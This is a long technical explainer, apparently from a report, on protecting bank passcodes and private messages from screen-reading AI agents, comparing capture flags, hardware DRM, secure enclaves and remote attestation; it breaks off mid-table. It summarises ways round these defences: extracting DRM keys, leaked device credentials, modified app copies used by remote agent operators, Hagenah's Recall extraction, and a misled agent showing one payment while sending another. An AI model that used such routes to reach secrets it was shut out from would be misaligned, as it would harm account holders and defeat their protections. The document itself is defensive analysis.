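The flag is most dependable against software that has no need to bypass it. This includes Recall and most agents that people install, since an agent that gets a blank screenshot can tell its user that it can't continue. The flag is therefore worth setting, provided the bank also marks the passcode as sensitive on Android and doesn't rely on the flag alone.

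The remote agent is a harder problem. On a rented Windows desktop, the app may be running in the kind of remote session or virtual machine where IOActive found that the flag can fail open. A rented phone with a recent version of Android would hide the window more reliably, but its operator could install an altered copy of the bank's app with the flag removed. The bank can't prevent this with another app setting, because the operator controls the app. It would have to find out what software the remote device is running before sending the passcode.

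## Does the copy protection built for films do better?

Hardware DRM, the copy protection that streaming services use for their best picture quality, hides video from a screen-reading agent much more reliably than a capture-exclusion flag hides a window. The services check a viewer's device before they release a film to it. But attackers have repeatedly got past parts of hardware DRM since 2010, and film services can tolerate those failures in ways a bank or a messaging app mostly can't.

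### How a film reaches the screen

Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis (2023), in *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems for Secure Mobile Content*, compared three widely used systems: Google's Widevine, Apple's FairPlay and Microsoft's PlayReady. The details differ, but at the highest level of protection the process looks roughly like this:

1. The service encrypts the film in advance. It puts the encrypted copy on ordinary download servers and gives the keys to a separate licence server.
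2. When someone presses play, the DRM software on their device sends the licence server a request that names the film's key. The device proves its identity with credentials that trace back to its manufacturer.
3. The licence server checks those credentials, looks up how well the device protects video, and confirms that the viewer has paid. It then sends the film's key, encrypted so that only that device can use it.
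4. A secure enclave in the device recovers the key and decrypts the film.
5. The decoded frames travel to the display hardware by a protected route that ordinary software can't read.
6. If the display is a separate monitor or television, the device encrypts the picture again for the cable. This layer is called HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection).

In *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit*, Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022) worked out how Android phones get their Widevine credentials. Each phone contains a root key, which it normally uses once, to fetch a certificate and its private key. The phone then uses that certificate to request film keys. Anyone who extracts the root key can therefore impersonate the phone.

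The check on the cable can stop honest viewers from watching a film. Microsoft's *Hardware DRM*, a guide for app developers, warns that PlayReady applies the limits of a PC's least capable monitor to all its monitors. If a film's licence requires HDCP and one of two monitors lacks it, the film won't play on either.

### Security levels

Widevine and PlayReady grade devices by how much of this work happens in protected hardware.

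| Level | Where the device handles keys | Where the decoded picture sits | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widevine L1 | Secure enclave | Protected hardware | HD and 4K on certified phones and televisions |
| Widevine L2 | Secure enclave | Ordinary memory | Very few devices |
| Widevine L3 | Ordinary software | Ordinary memory | Desktop browsers and modified phones |
| PlayReady SL3000 | Secure enclave | Protected hardware | 4K on televisions and some Windows PCs |
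| PlayReady SL2000 | Usually ordinary software | Usually ordinary memory | Standard and high definition on PCs |
| PlayReady SL150 | No protection | No protection | Testing only |

Only L1 and SL3000 are hardware DRM in the full sense. Fora Soft, a company that builds video software, points out that owners can't upgrade a device to L1, because the level depends on its chip and factory certification. But an L1 Android phone drops to L3 if its owner takes full control of the system.

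Streaming services usually send a lower-resolution picture to devices with weaker copy protection. In November 2026 Disney+ limited video to 720p in every computer browser, while Netflix allowed up to 1080p in Chrome on a Mac. This is a sensible compromise for films, because a blurry copy is worth less to a pirate. But a six-digit passcode is as easy to read at 480p as in 4K, so a bank would have to refuse devices with weaker protection.

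### Why the screenshot comes out black

With hardware DRM, the operating system never has the decoded film, so an agent with administrator rights can control the operating system but still can't get the picture from it.

IOActive compares hardware DRM with the Windows flag and concludes that there is "no software path" for disabling hardware DRM, so an attacker would have to attack the hardware. Hardware DRM also still works in remote desktop sessions, where the flag can fail and allow capture. When a check fails, the service refuses the licence or lowers the picture quality.

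None of this applies to the software levels. At L3, the keys and decoded frames are in ordinary memory, where the operating system can access them.

### Sixteen years of published breaks

HDCP was the first of these layers to fail. In September 2010, someone posted online the master key that the HDCP authority uses to compute every licensed device's private key. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explained that anyone with the master key could make working keys for unlicensed devices or decrypt the picture on the cable. Researchers had warned in 2001 that the master key could be reconstructed from a modest number of device keys.

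Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed that the leaked key worked. According to TechSpot, the company expected licensed manufacturers to keep using HDCP and pointed to legal remedies against anyone who sold a device that exploited the leak. Most major studios now require a later version, HDCP 2.2, for 4K. The leak matters little for software agents because exploiting it requires equipment connected to the cable.

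Widevine's software level, L3, failed in January 2019. Android Police (2019) reported that a researcher, David Buchanan, had broken it after "a few evenings of work" by recovering a key hidden in its code. He published no working tool before Google fixed the weakness, but another developer released one in 2020. Google promised to update the software and said that L1 and L2 were unaffected (KrebsOnSecurity, 2020). Patat and colleagues later recovered the L3 root key on Android, reported it to Google and gave up the keys they had extracted. Researchers were still working on L3 in 2025, when a speaker discussed it at the hack.lu security conference.

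These attacks targeted software running on a machine that the attacker controlled. In *Wideshears*, Zhao (2021) also got into Widevine's hardware level, known as L1, and recovered a Google Pixel 4 XL's root credentials from its secure enclave. According to Rafi and colleagues, Zhao did this by defeating a defence that randomises where a program sits in memory, which suggests a weakness in the enclave's software rather than the chip's circuits. Fora Soft reports that in December 2021 somebody posted a working L1 module taken from a Lenovo tablet, together with scripts for downloading films in 4K.

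Security Explorations' *Microsoft PlayReady security research* (2022) describes how the lab used a fake device identity to open the whole film library of the television company CANAL+. In 2024 the lab showed that an attacker could extract the keys to films on services including Netflix and Amazon Prime Video from PlayReady's software-level protection on Windows 10 and 11. The lab's founder, Adam Gowdiak, told SecurityWeek that the attacker needed only Windows and a subscription.

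This attack also worked on computers with hardware DRM. Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* explains that the owner of a PC could turn the hardware protection off, and every service the lab tested then accepted software-level protection instead. A service that required hardware protection could not have served subscribers whose PCs lacked it.

In the summer of 2025 an anonymous account published PlayReady certificates, the credentials that identify genuine devices, including some for SL3000. TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions* reports that Microsoft had GitHub remove the SL3000 certificates and Amazon suspended accounts that used leaked certificates. The trade site Red Hot Cyber wrote that the source of the leak was unknown.

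That August, Security Explorations reported that Microsoft's service for issuing certificates to Windows PCs would also issue them to machines that did not exist. The lab found no limit on how many a person could request.

### Is there really no software path?

IOActive's claim holds up for screenshots. No ordinary capture program in these cases read a hardware-protected picture from an unmodified device. Fora Soft likewise knows of no public break that works against L1 in general, only of keys extracted from individual devices.

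The claim is too strong for the whole system, because an attacker with a film's key can decrypt the film elsewhere and doesn't need the picture on the screen. Attackers obtained keys without opening a chip, by exploiting weak software inside an enclave, making a PC fall back to software DRM, or borrowing another device's credentials.

An installed agent with normal permissions could not do any of this by accident. A PC's owner could help it by turning off hardware DRM, but only if the service accepted software-level DRM. A company running remote agents could do more, because it might present leaked credentials to the licence server and sign in with the customer's password.

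### Revoking a device

When a device's credentials leak, the DRM company can stop licence servers from accepting them. Microsoft's *What is PlayReady Revocation* explains that Microsoft adds the certificate to a list, and companies that run PlayReady servers must update their copy every week. Their servers then refuse licences to any device on the list, although a company can choose to ignore particular entries. To restore a device's access, someone has to replace the revoked part or Microsoft has to take it off the list.

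Revocation can work well when a company controls the replacement. In October 2025 Widevine issued a compulsory update for its desktop browser software and revoked the old versions on 20 January 2026. Browsers that still used them could no longer get licences.

The CANAL+ case went much less smoothly. Security Explorations told Microsoft about a compromised set-top-box certificate in 2022, and Microsoft revoked it in August 2024. Bournemouth University CERT's *Microsoft PlayReady deficiencies / content key sniffing on Windows* reposts a notice in which the lab says Microsoft told it that revocation follows large-scale piracy or strong pressure from content owners. After the revocation, the lab got its tool working again in less than an hour with an identity from a Windows PC. Gowdiak concluded that revocation was "rather irrelevant" when hundreds of millions of Windows identities would also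 work.

A bank would need a much quicker response. With weekly updates, a compromised device could keep receiving passcodes for days after Microsoft had acted. The theft of one customer's savings would also not count as large-scale piracy or prompt a complaint from a film studio. Because Microsoft can revoke the certificate for a whole model, one leak could cut off every customer who owned that model.

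### Why films can survive a leak

Protected films reach pirate sites "almost without exception", according to TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub* (2025). Streaming services survive because they sell the same film to millions of people, most of whom would rather pay than search for a copy. Revoking a device that leaks its keys helps protect the next film.

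Revoking a device that leaked a film can still protect later releases. But a private message's value depends on nobody else having read it, so revoking the device achieves nothing once an agent has sent the message to a company's servers. A one-time passcode falls between the two, since it becomes worthless within minutes but a leak can do all its damage before then.

Rafi and colleagues report that most streaming apps encrypt a given film or programme with the same keys for every customer, so one extracted key opens every customer's copy. Banks would have one advantage, because they could use a new key for each passcode, and a thief who extracted one key would learn only one passcode. But a thief who obtained a device's identity and the customer's login could still request the rest.

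### Sending a bank balance as a film

Hardware DRM protects video, so a bank using it would have to turn the passcode into video before sending it to the customer's phone. The bank's server would draw the digits, encode them as a short video, encrypt it and stream it. If the app drew the digits itself, as apps normally do, they would already be in ordinary memory. Patat and colleagues mention that Android's DRM functions can also protect other kinds of data. They could protect a passcode on its way to the phone, but an app would need the digits in readable form to draw them.

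This is feasible for a passcode or a balance, which changes rarely and needs no reply. The bank would need a licence server, an agreement with each DRM company and customers with certified devices. Customers who used Chrome on a Mac or had rooted or jailbroken their phone would not see the passcode, and neither would some with an old second monitor. If the bank showed those customers ordinary text instead, an agent's operator could ask for ordinary text too.

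Chat would be harder to protect with DRM. People type their replies on an ordinary keyboard, so DRM would cover at most one side of the conversation. DRM also relies on a licence server that hands out keys, and whoever ran that server could decrypt the messages. Signal uses end-to-end encryption so that no server can decrypt them.

The owner of the device would also lose the ability to select, copy, search or translate the words, because they would be in a video, and a screen reader would have no text to read aloud. The bank could add the digits to the accessibility tree, but then an agent could read them there, except on systems such as recent Android that let apps reserve text for accessibility tools. Reading the passcode aloud would not solve the problem either. Microsoft's rules for hardware DRM require the highest security level only for the picture, while the sound may use the software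 level or no encryption at all. Patat and colleagues found that Netflix was leaving its audio tracks unprotected, and according to Rafi and colleagues, Netflix had not realised this.

OnlyFans, a subscription site where people sell their own photos and videos, uses Widevine, a film protection system, for more personal material. In April 2025 its owner asked GitHub to remove code that it said was designed to get round the protection. OnlyFans avoids most of the difficulties a bank would face, because the material it protects is already video.

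### What the law adds

The companies behind DRM also rely on the law. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools made mainly for that purpose. Article 6 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive requires member states to provide similar protection.

Rafi and colleagues write that companies had raised such claims in nearly 50 reported cases in US federal courts by 2016. US officials widened the exemption for security research in 2018, but in 2020 Google still had GitHub take down code that contained secret Widevine keys.

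These laws could apply to an owner who lets an agent past the protection, depending on what the agent reads. Under section 1201, bypassing a measure is unlawful only if the copyright holder has not authorised it. Studios have not authorised subscribers to defeat their DRM, so somebody who did this to let an agent watch a film would probably break the law. Copyright doesn't cover bare facts such as a passcode or a balance, though a bank might claim copyright in the design of the page around them.

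A reader commenting on Princeton CITP's post argued that the person using a computer usually holds the copyright in what it shows. In a chat, though, the phone's owner holds the copyright only in the messages they wrote, and their friends hold it in theirs, at least in those long enough to qualify. The owner could therefore authorise an agent to read their own side of the conversation but not their friends', which is close to Signal's argument about consent.

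American courts disagree about how far section 1201 extends. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage door openers, a federal appeals court held that a bypass violates the section only if it has some reasonable connection to the rights that copyright protects. Another appeals court rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). It found MDY liable for selling a program that played *World of Warcraft* for its user and avoided the game's bot detection.

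The *MDY* decision suggests that an agent's maker faces more legal risk than its user. A company that advertised an agent able to defeat hardware DRM would be an obvious defendant, so established companies have a strong reason not to build one. An agent that takes an ordinary screenshot and gets a black rectangle has not bypassed the protection.

### Which observers it stops

Suppose that a bank did send its passcode as protected video, and refused every device below L1 or SL3000.

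The snapshot feature would not capture it. Recall does not store DRM-protected content, and the hardware would give it nothing to store anyway.

An installed agent would capture a black rectangle instead of the passcode, even if its owner gave it administrator rights. Switching the PC to software DRM would not help, because the bank would then refuse to send the passcode.

Against a built-in agent, hardware DRM should be much stronger than the flag, because the protection does not depend on the assistant's maker choosing to respect it. Doubao's permission to read the finished picture from memory should not reveal frames that never enter ordinary memory. The bank would still have to trust the phone's maker, which controls the signed software that the phone loads at startup.

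Most remote agents would fail at the licence request because they run in containers or ordinary virtual desktops, which have no certified hardware. An operator that rented out real phones could display the passcode on a phone but not capture it in a screenshot. Leaked credentials remain the main way round the protection, and the bank would depend on the DRM company to revoke them quickly.

HDCP protects the picture only as far as the monitor, and nothing else in the system stops a phone camera on a stand beside the keyboard from reading the digits as easily as the customer does.

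## Do secure enclaves keep data from a screen reader?

A secure enclave can hold any kind of data, including messages, bank records and archived screenshots, whereas hardware DRM protects only video. But the data has to leave the enclave for anyone to read it, and once an app shows it in an ordinary window, a screen-reading agent can read it too.

Some companies also run AI models inside enclaves on their servers, so that a model can work on a person's data without the companies' own staff seeing it.

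### Recall's vault

Microsoft's Recall is a good test of the first use, because its archive holds what a screen-reading agent would see. In 2024 Alexander Hagenah, an executive director at the Swiss financial infrastructure company SIX, released a program that copied the archive, which was then unencrypted. That June, Microsoft promised in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that Recall would decrypt snapshots only when the owner signed in, which it called "just in time" decryption.

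Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the finished design. In outline, it works like this:

1. Recall encrypts each snapshot with its own key. The computer's security chip protects the keys, and only code in the enclave can use them.
2. To look something up, the owner proves who they are through Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, normally with their face or a fingerprint.
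3. The enclave decrypts the data it needs and runs the search.
4. A background service passes the results to the program that draws Recall's timeline on the screen.
5. After a while the authorization expires, and the owner has to sign in again.

A layer of software beneath Windows, called a hypervisor, separates the enclave's memory from everything else on the computer, including administrators and the core of Windows. The computer can't release the keys unless it has started securely. Microsoft's attack team spent months testing the design, and the company hired an outside firm to do the same.

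The weak point is the fourth step. Microsoft's description puts the timeline program outside the enclave and calls it "untrusted".

### Hagenah's second report

On 6 March 2026 Hagenah reported to Microsoft that an attacker could still copy Recall's contents. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, he had looked at the timeline program, which receives screenshots and text after the enclave has decrypted them. He had not broken the encryption, and he called the enclave "rock solid". Windows does little to stop other software that the same user is running from interfering with the timeline program.

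Hagenah's demonstration program waits until the owner opens Recall and signs in, then collects the data. It needs neither administrator rights nor a flaw in the core of Windows. Even without a sign-in, the program can copy the most recent snapshot, read some information about the archive, and delete the whole archive, according to Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*.

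A second researcher, Kevin Beaumont, tested Recall separately that month and also found that an ordinary program could read its database. His security software raised no alert, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026).

Microsoft closed Hagenah's case on 3 April, ruling that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". David Weston, a Microsoft security vice president, said in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* that nothing had bypassed a security boundary. He added that limits on how long each sign-in lasts and on repeated requests reduce the harm malicious queries can do.

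### Was it a vulnerability?

Some commentators sided with Microsoft. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* argues that Recall does what Microsoft said it would, and that Hagenah showed only that software a person runs after signing in can reach that person's data. Windows deliberately lets programs interact in this way, and Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) points out that antivirus software depends on it. IOActive's test of Signal's Windows app also relied on this interaction.

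This argument explains why Microsoft does not treat the problem as a bug in Recall alone. The problem still matters, because Recall's archive would give malware everything the owner had looked at before the malware was installed. Without the archive, malware with this much access could still take its own screenshots, but only from that day on.

Two statements in Microsoft's 2024 description also count against the ruling. Microsoft wrote that the sign-in "restricts attempts by latent malware" to "ride along" when the owner authenticates. Hagenah's program does ride along, although "restricts" is weaker than "prevents". Microsoft also wrote that only information the user requests while using Recall leaves the enclave. According to CSO Online, Hagenah's program extracts everything Recall has ever captured, whether or not the owner asked to see it. The enclave evidently can't distinguish the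 owner's requests from those of a program riding on the owner's sign-in.

Hagenah also disputes Weston's point about time limits. According to TechSpot, he says his program can get past them. Overall, he concluded that the vault is real but "the trust boundary ends too early".

Microsoft never claimed that Windows protects a person from software running under their own account, so Hagenah broke no boundary that Windows enforces. But Microsoft had said the new design would limit this kind of attack, and the design limits it much less than a reader of the 2024 description would expect.

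Few people are exposed at present. Recall is optional, and in April 2026 fewer than 10 per cent of Windows 11 PCs could run it, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (2026). In October Microsoft was testing an alternative called Context Vault, which takes no automatic screenshots. People have to install it themselves and choose what to put in it, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*. This reduces the risk more simply than an enclave does, because there are no automatic screenshots to steal.

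An AI agent that can run its own code in the owner's session has the same access as Hagenah's program. An agent that can only click and take screenshots has less access, because it can't supply the owner's face or fingerprint.

### The last step to the screen

Hagenah told CSO Online that Microsoft could quickly protect the timeline program against interference, which would stop his particular technique. He said a lasting fix would have to keep the decrypted data in protected software until it was on the display, because otherwise someone would find a way in.

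Microsoft planned something like this, called secure output, for every app in Palladium, and hardware DRM now does it for films. Recall's timeline would be harder to protect because people search it, scroll through it and copy text from it, and screen readers need to read the text.

Enclaves work much better for secrets that nobody has to read. Android's Keystore holds an app's encryption keys in protected hardware, where the app can use them but cannot read them. *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features* (Bove, 2023) analysed 170,516 popular Android apps, excluding games, and found code that refers to the Keystore in 32 per cent of them and in more than 65 per cent of the finance apps. Some of this code came with software libraries and may never run.

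A bank could replace its six-digit passcode with a signing key kept in the phone's protected hardware. The bank would send the phone a random number, the customer would touch the fingerprint sensor, and the hardware would sign the number. An agent watching the screen would see no code to copy. But the customer could still approve the wrong payment, because malware or a misled agent could show them one payment while sending the bank another.

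### A trusted screen on Android

*Android Protected Confirmation* (Danisevskis, 2018) describes a feature Google built for this problem, and presents it as the first of its kind on a major mobile operating system. When an app asks the user to confirm a payment, control of the display passes from Android to a small program in the phone's protected hardware. That program fills the screen with a short message, such as a request to send $500 to a named person. The user accepts by pressing a physical button, or an on-screen button if the phone has no suitable physical one.

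The protected hardware then authenticates the user's answer and signs the message with a key reserved for this purpose. The bank checks that the signature is valid, that the key requires a trusted confirmation, and that the message is not an old one sent again. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, the result can be trusted even if an attacker controls Android and its kernel.

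Protected Confirmation would be a strong defence against an agent that acts without permission, because the agent can tap buttons inside Android but Android doesn't control the confirmation screen. Phone makers have to enforce this separation in the hardware too. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation implementation* requires trusted firmware in every component involved, especially the one that drives the display, since a compromised display could keep the user from seeing the message.

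Android Protected Confirmation, which shows a message on a trusted screen, does not keep that message secret. Google's developer guide to the feature warns against using it for sensitive information that an app wouldn't ordinarily show on the device. The app writes the message in ordinary memory before the trusted screen appears, and gets the text back afterwards. A bank could therefore use the feature to confirm a payment, but not to hide a passcode.

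Hardly anyone used the feature. Android's rules for phone makers recommended it but didn't require it, and in Bove's 2023 study just four apps contained any code for it. In all four, the code came from a software library, and Bove found no app whose own developers had called the feature. An earlier survey of 112,886 apps had found none that used it. The researchers behind that survey also asked developers to try the feature, but the developers couldn't get it to work and described the documentation as complex.

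In April 2023, Google's *Secure mobile payment transactions enabled by Android Protected Confirmation* (2023) announced a pilot in which customers of the Swiss bank UBS with recent Pixel phones could confirm payments using Android Protected Confirmation. By January 2024, ROSS (2024) reported in *Google actually quietly killed Android’s built-in secure transaction protection mechanism* that Google had dropped the feature and that Pixel was the only brand to support it.

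Johnson gives the reasons for the deprecation in *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a note attached to the change in Android's code. Each phone maker had to write and maintain a large amount of display code for its own protected hardware, and no single version could work for all of them. App developers preferred Keystore keys that work only after the user has authenticated, which Johnson calls less secure but more widely available.

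The feature's current status is unclear. A later change, kept in OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid at least part of the withdrawal, which it described as "inadvertent". Google's guide still describes the feature without mentioning the withdrawal. Either way, a bank can't rely on its customers having it.

### Sealing the agent's own processing

The second use of enclaves accepts that an agent will see the screen and tries to limit who else does. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or a laptop. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Apple's works roughly as follows:

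1. Apple records a fingerprint of each version of its server software in a public log, which it can add to but can't secretly alter.
2. Before a phone sends a request, the servers supply signed statements of the software they are running.
3. The phone checks these statements against the log and refuses to use any server that doesn't match.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has accepted can read it.
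5. A server processes the request, returns the answer and keeps nothing. Apple says that even its own engineers have no way to log in and look.

Here the customer's phone uses remote attestation to check the company, whereas a bank that attests a customer's phone is checking the customer.

The phone does the checking automatically, and users can verify very little themselves. An iPhone can produce a report listing the requests it has sent to Apple's servers, but few people could judge the software that handled them, so outside researchers do that. Apple publishes its server software for them to inspect, lets them run a copy on a Mac, and offers rewards for finding flaws. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* says that "key parts" of the company's AI security architecture are open source, that outside experts audit them, and that they are "binary transparent", meaning the public can check released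 software against a published record.

A matching fingerprint proves that a server runs the published software, but not that the software is harmless, so the protection depends on how carefully people inspect it. Public inspection partly answers Whittaker's objection that, with confidential computing, the company still decides how much privacy to provide. Apple could still weaken its service's privacy, but only in software that outsiders can examine.

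Google doesn't say that the screenshots Gemini takes while operating other apps go through an enclave. When it discusses that feature, it describes permissions, confirmations before purchases and a visible progress notice. It names Private AI Compute as a safeguard for "ambient data" used by features that make suggestions unprompted, such as Magic Cue. It also names protected KVM, which isolates sensitive processing on the phone from the rest of Android. Protected KVM earned a demanding security certification after testing by the laboratory Dekra, according to Slashdot's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve SESIP Level 5*.

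Processing screen data inside a secure enclave would be a real improvement for a chat app, because a user could ask an assistant to summarise a conversation without the other people's messages ending up in a company's records. It would help a bank much less. An agent that reads a passcode inside an enclave can still type it into the wrong page, and a hidden instruction can mislead a model as easily inside an enclave as outside one.

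### Attacks on the server's memory

In autumn 2025, three studies showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the enclaves in Intel and AMD processors. In each study, the researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | Enclaves affected | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | The contents of Intel enclaves, and a way to defeat AMD's attestation |
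| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | The key a server uses to sign its attestation |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Signing keys, including ones that undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips |

The failure was in the encryption of data in the server's main memory. Intel's early enclaves used a stronger method that could cover only a small amount of memory. To protect whole servers at full speed, Intel and AMD adopted a simpler method, in which the same data stored in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. Anyone who can watch the memory traffic can learn about the data from these repeated results.

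The attacks are cheap, but they require physical access to the machine, and TEE.fail also requires control of its operating system. A remote hacker or an agent on a customer's laptop has neither. A dishonest data-centre technician might have both, as might anyone who handles the server before delivery.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind fall outside the products' threat model, the list of dangers they were designed to resist, as their documentation had already stated. AMD said it did not plan a fix. The reply does little to reassure customers, because cloud companies sell enclaves as protection from the cloud company itself, whose technicians have physical access to the machines.

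A stolen signing key does more damage than a single broken server. An attacker can use it to falsely certify an ordinary computer as a genuine enclave, and people who check the certification will send that computer their data. Revoking the key afterwards, as DRM companies do with leaked device credentials, would not recover private messages already sent to the fake enclave.

How much this affects AI services depends on their design. Apple's servers use its own chips, which none of the three teams tested. Apple also says that it photographs and inspects server components before use, and it routes requests through an outside relay that hides the user's address, which makes it hard for an attacker who has compromised one server to direct a chosen person's requests to it. Google's service uses AMD's memory protection for part of its processing, so the findings apply to it more directly, though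 an attacker would first have to get inside one of Google's data centres. Users of either service have to trust the company's physical security and procedures as well as its cryptography.

### Which observers an enclave stops

For the bank, the answer depends on whether the customer has to read the secret. The table compares a passcode that the app displays with a signing key that stays in the phone's protected hardware.

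| Observer | Passcode shown in an ordinary window | Key that never leaves the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot feature | Saves it; the enclave protects only the stored copy | Has nothing to save |
| Installed agent | Reads it | Can't copy the key, even with administrator rights |
| Built-in agent | Reads it | Can't copy the key, unless the phone's maker has put a way to do so in the protected software |
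| Remote agent | Reads it if the app runs on the operator's machine | Doesn't have the key, which is on the customer's phone |
| Camera | Reads it | Has nothing to photograph |

An enclave therefore does not stop any of the five from reading a passcode on the screen. It can stop all of them from copying a key, but an agent on the customer's phone may still be able to persuade the customer to use that key for the wrong payment.

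## Can remote attestation keep agents away?

A phone's protected hardware prevents a key stored there from being copied, but the bank still has to decide whether to trust the phone. Remote attestation lets the bank's server reject an altered phone before sending any passcode.

Remote attestation works against modified phones and most emulators (programs that imitate a phone on another computer). It works much less well against an agent that the owner or the phone's maker has given access, because such an agent doesn't change the software that the basic check covers.

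### One check, step by step

Android's own version of the check is key attestation. A bank could use it like this:

1. The bank's server sends its app a fresh random number.
2. The app asks the phone's protected hardware to create a new pair of keys, and passes on the random number.
3. The hardware keeps the private key and issues a certificate for the public one. The certificate contains the random number and a description of the phone, and the hardware signs it with a special attestation key.
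4. The app sends the bank this certificate, along with others that link the attestation key to Google's root key.
5. The server checks the signatures and the random number, and makes sure that Google hasn't revoked any of the certificates.
6. The server compares the description with the bank's rules and decides whether to send the passcode.

Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers not to check the attestation on the phone itself. An altered phone could falsely report that it had passed.

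The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* lists what the certificate can contain. Four items matter most here.

- **Lock state.** The certificate records whether the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, is locked. A locked bootloader starts only a system with a valid signature.
- **System image.** The certificate includes a fingerprint of the key that verified the system's code at start-up. It also gives a result: "verified" if the key came from the phone's maker, "self-signed" if the owner installed it, "unverified" if the bootloader is unlocked, and "failed" if the check found a problem.
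- **Updates.** The certificate gives the version of Android and the dates of its security patches.
- **App identity.** The certificate names the app that asked for the key, with its version and a fingerprint of its developer's signing certificate.

The app's identity is weaker evidence than the lock state because Android, rather than the protected hardware, supplies it. A bank can rely on the identity only if the other items show that the phone started an unaltered system.

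The certificate describes the phone as it was when it created the key, so a bank that checks a phone only when a customer signs up will miss later changes. The certificate also doesn't cover the other apps on the phone or what the owner has allowed them to do.

### Google's levels

Few apps use key attestation directly. *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of how Android apps store keys, estimated that apps request an attestation for 0.98 per cent of the keys they create. Most debate about attestation on phones concerns Play Integrity, a Google service that handles attestation for developers. The app requests a verdict, Google evaluates the phone, and the app's server receives the result.

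The Play Integrity verdict covers whether the app matches the version on Google Play, whether the user got it there, and how much Google trusts the device. Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines the labels a device can receive.

| Label | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | On Android 13 and later, an attestation key that traces back to Google | The bootloader may be unlocked and the system uncertified |
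| Device | A genuine phone that Google has certified. On Android 13 and later, hardware proof that the bootloader is locked and the system is a certified maker's image | The phone may have had no recent security updates |
| Strong | On Android 13 and later, the device label plus security updates within the past year. On older versions, only hardware proof of a sound start-up | An older version of Android may be years out of date |
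| Virtual | An approved emulator, for apps released through Google Play Games for PC | The app isn't running on a phone |

A device can receive several labels at once. If it receives none, the verdict is blank, which Google says is a sign of an attack, a compromised system or an emulator that failed its checks. Developers get the device label by default and have to opt in to the basic and strong labels.

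In December 2024 Google announced that verdicts on Android 13 and later would rely more heavily on protected hardware, and it moved every developer to the new rules in May 2025. In *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, Google says the change cut the signals it has to collect from a device for the default verdict by about 90 per cent. This improves privacy. Google adds that the service blocks nobody, because each developer decides what to do with a verdict.

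### Apple's narrower promise

Apple's equivalent, App Attest, lets a server verify that a request comes from a genuine copy of its app on a genuine Apple device. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the app creates a key pair in the device's secure enclave and Apple certifies it. The server checks the certificate and stores the public key. The app then signs important requests with the private key, and a counter that must rise each time lets the server detect resent requests.

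Apple's certificate covers the app's identity, its version and how the user got it, for example through the App Store or a test programme. Apple extends the feature to macOS 27, according to *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), a session from its developer conference. On a Mac, the server can also check that the computer had its full security settings on.

On an iPhone, the certificate doesn't describe the operating system. The *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*, part of the German interior ministry's design for a national digital identity wallet, notes that App Attest doesn't verify the integrity of the device and that iPhones provide no hardware-backed report of their model or system version. The ministry plans to add its own tamper detection to the wallet app.

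### What happens to the verdict when an agent is present

If a customer installs an agent on an ordinary certified phone and lets it record the screen, the phone gets the same attestation labels as before, because the bootloader is still locked, the system image is the same and the bank's app is genuine.

A preinstalled agent is even harder to detect with attestation, because the phone's maker signs it along with the rest of the system. A phone like Doubao's, whose assistant has permission to capture protected windows, would still return "verified" as long as it started the maker's own software.

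Google offers an optional signal, called app access risk, that addresses the problem more directly. It shows whether other apps are running with permission to view the screen, control the phone or draw over the bank's app. It labels these apps "known" if they came from Google Play or were preloaded by the phone's maker, and "unknown" otherwise.

The signal would probably catch an installed agent, but it has four limits.

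- It reports permissions, not behaviour. A bank can't tell an agent that is reading the passcode from a screen recorder that the customer forgot to close.
- The two groups show where an app came from, not whether it is safe. If a bank refused only unknown apps, it would admit any agent from Google Play and refuse one that the customer had written.
- It leaves out accessibility services that have passed an extra Google review. This spares people who use screen readers, but it also means that the bank has to trust Google's review.
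- It can come back empty, for instance if the bank's app didn't come from Google Play or the device isn't a phone or tablet.

Google's definitions don't mention AI assistants, so it's unclear whether Gemini triggers the signal when it operates an app. Even if it did, Gemini would appear among the known apps.

When the signal appears, a bank can ask the customer to close risky apps instead of refusing service. Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* describes prompts that ask the user to close either unknown risky apps or all risky apps. This seems about right for a passcode, since a customer could close an agent for half a minute and then restart it. Apple's App Attest documentation describes no comparable signal.

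### The five observers

| Observer | Does the start-up and app check reveal it? | Does app access risk reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
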